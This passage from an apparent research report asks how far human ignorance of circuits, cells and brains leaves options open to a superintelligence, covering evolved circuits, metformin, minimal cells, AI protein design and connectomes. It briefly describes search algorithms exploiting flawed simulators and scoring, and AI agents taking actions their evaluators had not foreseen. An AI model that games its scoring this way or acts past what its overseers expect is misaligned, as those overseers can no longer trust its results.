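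In this case, physicists know how silicon behaves but haven't worked out all the consequences. To use all of the chip's physics deliberately, a designer would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage of the design. Designers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts that they can understand separately and restricting how those parts interact. These restrictions make circuits easier to understand but exclude designs like the evolved one. People miss some options because they have chosen to work only with systems they can understand.

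The evolved circuit was also fragile. It worked across the 10 °C range during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, though another circuit came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there.

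*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Paul Layzell had built a board on which software could connect transistors in any combination. He used an evolutionary algorithm to look for an oscillator with ten transistors and a target frequency of 25 kHz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. The algorithm sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well. An engineer building an oscillator would treat such signals as noise to keep out, but a search could use them because they had a regular source.

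The successful oscillators were hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the circuit did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell conclude that it would be practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation, because whoever writes the simulation decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. A forecaster's list of options has the same limitation, since it contains only the interactions the forecaster has thought of.

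At least one device has developed a sensor whose design nobody specified. In 1958 Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where iron threads grew along the paths that carried the most current. He supplied more current whenever the dish behaved as he wanted. In about half a day the threads formed a structure that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

### Surprises inside simulations

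Simulations can surprise people too, even though programmers wrote all the rules. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one, a team searched for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk, covering every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They expected no solution for the case in which no foot touched the ground, but the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

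Another team disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and left it holding the box.

Those solutions were legitimate, but other hidden options existed only in simulation, because the model was wrong. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had not excluded. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then returned an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

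Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes such results look more predictable than they were. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often searches surprise their designers, because the organisers asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions. Systems other than evolutionary algorithms also produce such surprises. In 2026, AI agents took actions that their evaluators had not foreseen.

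### A drug without a settled explanation

Thompson's algorithm scored circuits without a theory of how they worked. Medicine, too, sometimes adopts treatments because they work, without a theory of how. Metformin is the most widely prescribed drug for type 2 diabetes. The review *From Diabetes to Degenerative Diseases* traces it to a traditional herbal remedy, *Galega officinalis*, and credits the French physician Jean Sterne with introducing it as a treatment for high blood sugar in 1957. Chemists had synthesised the compound in 1922, and more than 150 million people now take it each year, according to *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology*.

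Researchers still disagree about how metformin works. *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the explanation has changed. Before the 1990s, researchers thought metformin mainly made tissues such as the intestines use more glucose. Better tracing methods then suggested that it reduced the liver's glucose production, supposedly by blocking complex I, an enzyme that cells need to extract energy from food. Researchers later rejected that mechanism because it requires drug concentrations that patients on standard doses reach only in their intestines.

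Sebo and colleagues argue that metformin does block complex I, but in the lining of the intestine. They bred mice whose intestinal lining made a yeast enzyme that performs much of complex I's function and that metformin does not block. Metformin increased the intestine's uptake of glucose in ordinary mice but not in the altered ones. The experiments used male mice, although blood measurements from patients fit this explanation.

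*Beyond the Liver* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reviews evidence that low doses of metformin act partly through Rap1, a signalling protein in the brain. Mice that lacked Rap1 in the forebrain responded much less to these doses, but nobody has established that the mechanism matters in humans. The intestine and the brain could both contribute to the drug's effect.

Doctors could use the treatment before this dispute was settled, because they could measure a patient's blood sugar before and after. An agent can therefore use an option before anyone understands it, as long as it can tell that the option works. This makes premise 4 (that a superintelligence could learn enough about biology and the brain to use the options there) easier to satisfy, because the superintelligence would not always need to learn the mechanism.

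Metformin also counts slightly against premise 2. People found it without knowing how it worked, so ignorance of a mechanism does not always hide the option, but the process was slow. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes a long chain of human experimentation, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. The story of one successful drug also leaves out the remedies that people tried and abandoned.

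### Telling options from obstacles

Ignorance hides obstacles as well as options, but the two need not cancel out, because an agent can choose the option it judges best instead of an average one. A simple model, made up for this report, shows how much the outcome depends on the quality of that judgement.

Suppose an agent can choose among *n* options whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The agent cannot see the true values, but it has an estimate of each. The estimates have a correlation of *r* with the true values, where 0 means that they carry no information and 1 means that they rank the options perfectly. An option whose estimate lies *z* standard deviations above the average has an expected true value *r·z·σ* above the average. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it can therefore expect to beat the average option by

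*r · σ · E[max of n standard normals]*

where the last factor is the expected size of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This factor is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. The table gives the expected gain in units of σ.

| Number of options | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
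| 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 2.43 | 4.38 |

Going from a thousand options to a million increases the gain by only 50%. An agent with a thousand options and an *r* of 0.1 could get the same increase by raising *r* to 0.15.

In the model, obstacles lower the value of the average option. Most arbitrary changes to a working cell probably do harm, so suppose that the average change is 2σ worse than leaving the cell alone. An agent that picks the best-looking of 1,000 changes should then expect to end up 1.68σ worse off than if it had left the cell alone when its *r* is 0.1, and 0.92σ better off when its *r* is 0.9. It breaks even at an *r* of about 0.62. An agent that knew its *r* was lower than that would leave the cell alone, which would avoid harm from hidden obstacles but also forgo any benefit from hidden options.

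Premise 2 depends on the difference between the agent's *r* and ours. If people choose among 1,000 options with an *r* of 0.1 and a superintelligence chooses among the same options with an *r* of 0.9, the superintelligence can expect to do 2.6σ better. If it shares our ignorance and also has an *r* of 0.1, it gains only by thinking of more options, and even choosing among a million would put it just 0.16σ ahead. Human ignorance of a domain therefore helps a superintelligence mainly to the extent that it can learn which options work.

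A low *r* also makes the agent's chosen option look much better than it is. With 1,000 options and an *r* of 0.1, the chosen option's estimated value is 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its true value is only 0.32 standard deviations above average. The carbon atoms piled on a single point are an extreme case, in which the search selected an arrangement that scored well because of an error in the energy model.

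Drug discovery provides a more realistic version of this calculation. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, new methods may have let one chemist make 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Scannell and Bosley modelled a company that screens many candidates with an imperfect test and develops those that score above a threshold.

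When good candidates were rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between the test and the outcome in patients could offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates screened. If the correlation was very low, screening more candidates barely helped. In one comparison, finding each good candidate required screening 14 candidates with a single test that had a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with a series of three tests that had correlations of 0.6.

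Scannell and Bosley suggest that the available tests have become worse because the best laboratory models of disease led to good treatments, which left researchers with the diseases they model badly. Their simulations show only that this hypothesis could explain the trend. It fits the made-up model, in which a large increase in *n* achieves little if *r* is low.

They also distinguish a test's reliability from its validity. If independent random errors were the only reason *r* was as low as 0.1, averaging about 420 repeats of the test on every option would raise it to 0.9. Repetition does not help if the test measures the wrong thing, such as a mouse disease that differs from the human disease it is meant to model.

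The bell curve is also a simplification. If a few options are far better than the rest, the best of a large number could be much better than the table implies. The agent would still have to recognise it, which in Thompson's experiment depended on how he scored the circuits. His earlier attempts failed because he recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise a circuit's score. Once he measured the average voltage, the algorithm could rank circuits that were all still bad at the task. It could also test every circuit on the real chip, which no configuration could damage. Nobody could test arbitrary changes to a living person's brain as freely.

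## What is not yet understood in biology, and what AI has made predictable

Premise 3 is that humans understand biology and the brain poorly. In biology, researchers can check part of this by counting how many of an organism's genes have a known function. They can also predict what changing a gene will do, then change it and see whether they were right. AI has greatly improved some predictions in biology since 2020, so claims about how poorly people understand it go out of date quickly.

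### The minimal cell

A minimal cell is an organism with only the genes it needs to grow in a particular environment, such as a nutrient-rich broth. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, made a bacterium with a fully synthesised genome, called JCVI-syn1.0. Its 901 genes closely followed those of the natural microbe *Mycoplasma mycoides*. By 2016 the institute had cut the number to 473 in JCVI-syn3.0. This cell takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the natural microbe, and it needs nearly all its remaining genes.

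Even so, when the institute published its results, researchers had not identified a completely specific function for 149 of the 473 genes (31.5 percent), according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. They could not put 79 of the 149 into even a broad functional category.

The number has since fallen, but how far depends on what counts as knowing a gene's function. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, divide the original 149 genes into 84 with a general clue to their function, such as the type of reaction a protein speeds up, and about 65 with none. Other researchers had proposed functions for several dozen. That left 56 protein-coding genes with no informative description, and Mushegian and colleagues predicted functions for about a quarter of them. Roughly 40 remain, or about one in ten of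 the cell's protein-coding genes.

The new functions are predictions from computer comparisons with better-known proteins. For example, one essential protein resembles transporters that carry sugars into other bacteria. The minimal cell can digest a sugar called sialic acid but has no known way to import it, so this protein may be the transporter. It may instead import building blocks for DNA and RNA, and only an experiment could determine which.

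A gene listed as unexplained is a known unknown, because biologists can ask what it does, but the answer could be something they have not thought of. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, looked for such answers as an engineer would, by asking what jobs a cell has to do and which genes might do them. Researchers have since found that some of these genes do jobs nobody had considered at first, such as neutralizing the toxic by-products of the cell's own chemical errors.

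But many of the unexplained genes may do ordinary things. *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* points out that different organisms often do the same job with unrelated genes. When biologists compared the genomes of many species, they found no gene whose sequence all of them shared. A gene that resembles no known gene may therefore have a familiar function. Biologists would then know the job but not which gene does it, and this would hide fewer options from them than not knowing about the job.

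Some of the remaining puzzles are harder to explain this way. The minimal cell appears to have two systems for moving fat molecules from one side of its membrane to the other, and nobody knows why it would need both. Several of its unexplained proteins resemble parts of bacterial immune systems, which seem unnecessary in a cell that lives in laboratory broth.

### Unstudied genes in humans and microbes

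The human genome encodes about 20,000 proteins. *Functional unknomics* (Rocha, Jayaram et al., 2023) presents a database that ranks proteins by how much researchers know about them, and calls the least-known ones the "unknome". The database groups human proteins and their relatives in other species into 7,515 clusters. Each protein's score is based on the number of entries describing it in a standard catalogue of protein functions, with stronger evidence counting for more. Each cluster takes the score of its best-known member.

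The share of clusters scoring 2 or less fell from 43 percent to 23 percent in ten years. If it keeps roughly halving every decade, about one cluster in eight will still score that low in the early 2030s. Rocha and colleagues consider this progress slow and attribute it partly to researchers' habits, because the proteins best known in 2010 attracted the most new publications afterwards. The score is a rough measure, and they acknowledge that any definition of "known" is somewhat subjective. A high score means people have written a lot about a protein, but even well-studied proteins sometimes turn out to have extra roles.

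They also tested whether the neglected genes matter. They took 260 that humans share with fruit flies and reduced each gene's activity throughout the fly's body. In 62 cases (24 percent), all or nearly all of the flies failed to reach adulthood. Some of the other 198 genes affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress. Geneticists had missed this many essential genes despite studying fruit flies intensively for decades.

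People know even less about microbes as a whole. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* estimates that 40 to 60 percent of protein-coding genes in sequenced genomes have unknown functions. In *E. coli* K12, one of the most studied bacteria, about 1,600 genes (34 percent) lack experimental evidence of what they do.

These counts support premise 3, but they show a patchy ignorance that is shrinking. They also measure only what researchers know about the parts.

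### Why the parts do not give the whole

Before it made JCVI-syn3.0, the Venter Institute tried to design a minimal genome from what biologists already knew about each gene. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that the design, synthesised in eight segments, did not produce a living cell. The researchers then disrupted the genes of JCVI-syn1.0 at random to see which the cell could do without. They found 240 genes it could not survive without, 432 it coped easily without, and 229 in between.

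*Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports that removing all 432 "non-essential" genes together left a genome that could not support life. One reason is that genes can back each other up. If either of two genes can do a necessary job, the cell survives the loss of one but not of both, so each looks dispensable when a researcher tests it alone.

Checking for this becomes impractical as the groups of genes get larger. Testing 432 genes one at a time takes 432 experiments, testing every pair takes 93,096, and testing every group of three takes more than 13 million. Most genes probably do not interact in this way, so researchers could skip most of the tests, but they would need a good theory to know which ones.

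A gene's effect also depends on its surroundings. Which genes a minimal cell needs depends on the broth it grows in, because the cell can do without a gene for making a nutrient that the broth supplies. In animals, cells of different types carry almost the same DNA but fold it differently, and the folding influences which genes are active. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report on its AI model of the same name, notes that models predicting this folding from the DNA sequence alone need retraining for every new cell type. A newer model does better by also using laboratory measurements of how the DNA folds.

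Differences between individuals add to the difficulty. Rocha and colleagues warn that the effect of turning down one gene in their fly experiments can depend on the fly's other genes and the conditions in which it grew up. Researchers can breed flies to be alike and raise them in identical bottles, but people's genes and environments vary much more, so a change that helps one patient may do little for another.

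This result is mixed evidence for the argument about unknown unknowns. Interactions between genes create possibilities that nobody would find by studying genes one at a time, but they also create obstacles, such as the one researchers found with the minimal genome.

### Protein folding as a test case

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Predicting the shape from the chain was among the best-known unsolved problems in biology. Even if each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A computer that checked a trillion shapes a second would need more than 10²⁸ years to check them all. Calculating the shape from physics is also hard, because the forces that hold a folded protein together are weak and small errors in estimating them can favour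 the wrong shape. Yet many proteins fold in a fraction of a second, so finding the right shape does not require an exhaustive search.

AlphaFold 2, a program that Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds. It was trained on protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. Its predictions were good enough that its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and by 2022 a public database held a predicted structure for every protein in *Mycoplasma mycoides*.

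Biologists have all the shapes but still don't know what all the proteins do, and 56 genes in the minimal cell remain unexplained. The shapes did help with some of them. Mushegian and colleagues found only a weak match when they compared the amino-acid sequence of one essential protein with those of known proteins. Comparing its predicted shape gave more than 20 strong matches, all to a family of proteins that often bind fats in cell membranes. That is a useful clue to what the protein does, but the genes on either side of its gene are also essential and remain completely unexplained.

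The same work suggests that AlphaFold does not fully account for a protein's surroundings. Part of a membrane protein may cross the membrane, turn round and cross back. AlphaFold sometimes merged the two crossings into one long rod, while a program designed for membrane proteins predicted the turn. Perhaps AlphaFold made this error because it did not take the membrane into account. A single predicted shape also leaves out movement, which matters for any protein that works by changing shape, such as kinesin when it walks.

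People who disagree about superintelligence can each find support in this history. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect that molecular-scale engineering is mostly a cognitive challenge that a superintelligence could solve largely by thinking. AlphaFold fits that expectation in one respect, since nobody has to run a new experiment for each protein it predicts. It succeeded on a problem that biologists had struggled with for decades, using a better method of finding patterns in data they already had.

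Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to a narrow, specialised set of data that scientists assembled over decades. It is less clear that comparable data exist for what proteins do inside living cells, which varies by cell type. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can learn a great deal from a large, consistent record of experiments, but weak evidence that it could succeed without one.

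Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports a similar split among experts over whether AI will make it possible to design living things from scratch. Some were sceptical, perhaps because of the hype around AI models of biology, and others were strongly convinced. Nielsen, the physicist who criticised Vinge's idea of an unknowable future in 1998, is not a biologist but thinks people should take the goal seriously. He adds that AlphaFold 2 and its successors are becoming useful for design "despite significant limits that are still being overcome".

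For decades, biologists had wanted to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and AlphaFold gave them a much faster way to do it. Someone in 1990 who listed protein structure prediction as a future capability of AI would have been right.

### Designing proteins, genomes and cells

Designing a protein reverses the problem. The designer starts with what the protein should do and looks for a chain of amino acids that will do it. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, which can be useful in drugs and medical tests. In 2026 Anthropic had two of its Claude AI models design binders, and Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, made and tested them. Adaptyv reports that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. It worked on the project with Anthropic and sells laboratory services to protein designers, so independent tests would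 be more convincing.

Here too, people already knew of the possibility. Collison, in *Arc Discoveries*, calls designing antibodies, natural binders that the immune system makes, one of the great problems of medical biology. The individual proteins are new, but people specified in advance what each one should bind to.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where people can check the results fairly quickly. Binders, which are proteins that stick to a target, fit this pattern because an automated laboratory can test whether they stick. In the model of an agent choosing among many options, such tests raise *r* (how well the agent's estimates track the true values), but a protein that passes them may still do nothing useful in a patient.

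Other models work with whole genomes. A genome language model learns to continue a sequence of DNA letters much as a chatbot continues a sentence. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learned from roughly 128,000 genomes. According to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*, when researchers used it to write a small bacterial genome, the result lacked some critical elements and would probably not have worked in a real bacterium.

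The models did better with the much simpler genome of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. A team gave them an opening stretch of DNA to extend and had some of the results synthesised. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that 16 of the hundreds of genomes generated worked. Collison, who co-founded Arc, calls them the first functional genomes generated by AI.

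People had named writing working genomes as a goal long before these sequences existed, so a forecaster's list would already have included this capability. Nobody could have written down the particular sequences, which differ from any that researchers have found in nature, but Clarke describes them as variants of one well-known bacteriophage.

The models can produce a working genome without anyone understanding how its parts interact, as Thompson's algorithm did with circuits. But success with a bacteriophage is weak evidence that they can do the same for larger genomes, and the bacterial genome with missing elements suggests that the difficulty rises with the number of parts.

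Arc is also among the groups trying to build a "virtual cell", a model that would predict how a cell responds to a change such as a drug or the loss of a gene. If one worked well, it would address the weakness that the minimal cell exposed, since researchers could predict the effects of gene combinations without testing them all. To be useful, a virtual cell has to predict better than very simple methods do. Suppose that switching off gene A lowers the activity of some other gene by 10 units and switching off gene B lowers it by 5. The simplest forecast for switching off both adds the two effects, giving a fall of 15. This forecast is wrong when the genes interact, for example when each can compensate for the loss of the other. A model that does no better than addition across many pairs has learned nothing useful about interactions, however well its predictions match the data on average.

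At first, even a successful virtual cell would help biologists answer their existing questions faster. It might lead to options nobody had imagined if someone ran it on millions of combinations and examined the strangest results.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that Claude had found a previously unknown system in bacteriophages "with only high-level direction from our scientists". This search came closer to looking for something no one had imagined. Biologists first noticed CRISPR itself as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. It is a bacterial defence system, which scientists turned into a widely used tool for editing genes.

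The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), explains why this kind of discovery is hard to automate. Ordinary programs for searching DNA databases sort their results by features that people chose in advance, so they miss oddities that nobody anticipated. A human expert can notice such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could do both.

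Researchers asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes. From these they picked about 3,500 candidate systems, then chose 20 for detailed reports. One copy, reading raw DNA, found a long row of repeats, each about 200 letters long, beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown partner protein. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

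*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) points out that the enzyme itself was already known, so the claim of novelty rests on what surrounds it. The laboratory evidence is also limited. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's scientists reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment and found that the repeats give rise to many short RNA molecules, then saw the same when they put the repeats into *E. coli*. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs, and they have not established what the system is for. The preprint had not been peer-reviewed when Anthropic announced it.

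Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Mestre said that "it is essentially the same finding", but that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He said that information from his group might have reached the model through its training, or that Anthropic's scientists might have brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considered the second explanation more plausible.

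Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also stressed the human contribution, since four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He described AI as good at finding rare items in large amounts of data but less good at imaginative breakthroughs. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real change to give a model a broad instruction and let it judge what was interesting, rather than ask it to analyse a particular dataset. But he warned that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

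Whether people could find the system matters more here than who gets credit for it. If Mestre's account is right, a human group had already found ART. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. ART is therefore poor evidence that AI finds things in biology that humans cannot, but better evidence of AI's speed. The search took 21 hours, and Scripps News cites Anthropic's own claim that this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

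Nobody knows what ART does, so nobody can use it yet. If it turns out to edit genes, it will be a new tool for a purpose people identified long ago. If it does something else, it could add a kind of option nobody had foreseen.

Human researchers have recently found surprises of that kind in the same family of enzymes. Fierce Biotech's *Scientists discover free-floating bacterial gene that challenges cardinal rules of biology* describes how a doctoral student named Tang chose to study a group of these enzymes so obscure that biologists called it the Unknown Group. He expected the most interesting result to be where "the field knew nothing". He tagged one of the enzymes to pull it out of the cell while it was working. The work revealed a bacterial gene that floats free of the chromosome. IFLScience reports that Stanford scientists have more recently found a related defence system, DRT3, that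 appears to make DNA in a way biologists had not known about.

These discoveries support premise 2 more strongly than ART does so far, because they changed what biologists thought cells could do. Tang's reasoning is close to the premise. But people rarely write news stories about obscure enzymes that turn out to do something ordinary, so two successes don't show how often searching a poorly understood part of biology will lead to a discovery.

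## What is not yet understood about the brain, and how far it can be influenced

Biologists can list every gene in the minimal cell but cannot explain how some of them keep it alive. Neuroscientists face a similar gap between knowing a brain's parts and explaining how they work together. In a few animals, they can measure this gap using a connectome, a map of the animal's neurons and the synapses through which they pass signals. They use the map to predict what the neurons or the animal will do, then test the prediction by experiment. How far people can influence a brain is a separate question, because an agent might be able to steer a brain it could not explain, just as doctors prescribed metformin for decades without knowing how it worked.

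### The worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a major gap remained among the ventral cord neurons. Researchers have had longer to work with this connectome than with any other, so it is a fair test of what they can do with one.

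Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared the worm's wiring diagram with how signals travel through its neurons. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one head neuron at a time and recorded which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then ran the same experiment in a computer model built from the wiring diagram. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest. But the overall fit was so poor that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate (R² was below zero, where 1 is a perfect fit).

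One reason is that a wiring diagram does not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. One of the worm's neurons has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour but excites it, because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small signalling molecule with the opposite effect. Neuropeptides can also drift between cells and reach neurons that have no wired connection to the sender. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release, the wiring diagram matched the measurements better, but the match was still poor.

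The same laboratory later made the map much more useful by combining it with recordings. The model in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* includes a connection only where the worm has a synapse, but takes the strength of each connection from measured responses. In worms not used to fit the model, its predictions matched neurons' responses 92 percent as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. Versions with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that the worm does not have did not improve the model.

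This model explains responses between unconnected neurons as signals that pass through several others, while the 2023 study attributed some of them to drifting chemicals. The model's accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because fitting might adjust the model's connections to reproduce the effects of a drifting chemical. Either way, the map became a good predictor only after researchers had measured activity in living worms. A superintelligence with only the 1986 diagram would probably have needed those measurements too.

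Predicting behaviour is harder than predicting how neurons respond. Scientific American describes an atlas and computer model that let researchers infer what specific neurons are doing by watching a worm feed or move. Predicting behaviour from wiring has worked best for the circuits that control crawling. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still calls the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour "unresolved". Forty years after the first map of the worm's wiring, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposed the worm for a "first actual attempt" at explaining a whole brain from its molecules and neurons up.

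A simulated animal that moves convincingly is little help in judging progress. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed this by connecting a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly's body. The researchers fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired brain would have worked equally well.

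### The fly and the mouse

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger map, reconstructed from electron microscope images of one adult female fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned this map into a working model with very simple neurons. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts. When one fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. That voltage then leaks back towards its resting level unless it first reaches −45 millivolts, which makes the neuron fire too. The researchers adjusted only one number, how much a single synapse changes the voltage, and took the rest from earlier work.

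They used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region would make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model picked 11 types, and 10 of them worked when the researchers activated them with light in real flies. Four of the 95 types it rejected also worked. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. That figure overstates how well it predicts, because only 14 types had any effect and answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. Identifying 10 of the 14 with only one false positive is still impressive.

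Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent agreed with experiment, or 84 percent excluding the 106 cell types. One correct prediction was surprising because earlier work had suggested that certain taste neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that activating these neurons would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

All these predictions concern two fairly self-contained behaviours, feeding and cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so it made errors where neurons inhibit others that are already active. It also made errors where neuropeptides matter, and it has no hunger or other internal states. Nobody has shown that it can predict what a freely moving fly will do next.

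A map of one fly's brain also fits other flies' brains imperfectly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that the strongest connections were largely the same in the two brains it compared, but connection strengths in general were surprisingly variable. In a structure that flies need for learning, one brain had almost twice as many cells of the most common type as the other. The brains of two people with different experiences could differ much more.

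Neuroscientists have mapped only a small piece of the mouse brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from one mouse that combines the wiring of neurons with their activity. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, researchers recorded how more than 70,000 neurons in about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex responded to videos, then reconstructed roughly 60,000 neurons and 500 million synapses from the same tissue. An AI model trained on the recordings can predict how the neurons will respond to new kinds of images. But a cubic millimetre contains no complete path from the eye to a muscle, so the map cannot show how the mouse will act on what it sees.

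Even a perfect wiring map would not be enough to work out the physiological properties of individual neurons, such as how readily each one responds (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*). No such map exists for the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Premise 3 is therefore better supported for the human brain than for a bacterial cell.

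### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

When neuroscientists analyse a brain, they cannot compare their explanation with a known correct one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

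They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors only perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed at start-up and another did not, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

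Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, although the ones examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which regions influence which found some real influences and missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. The researchers could recognise those matches only because they knew which signals mattered.

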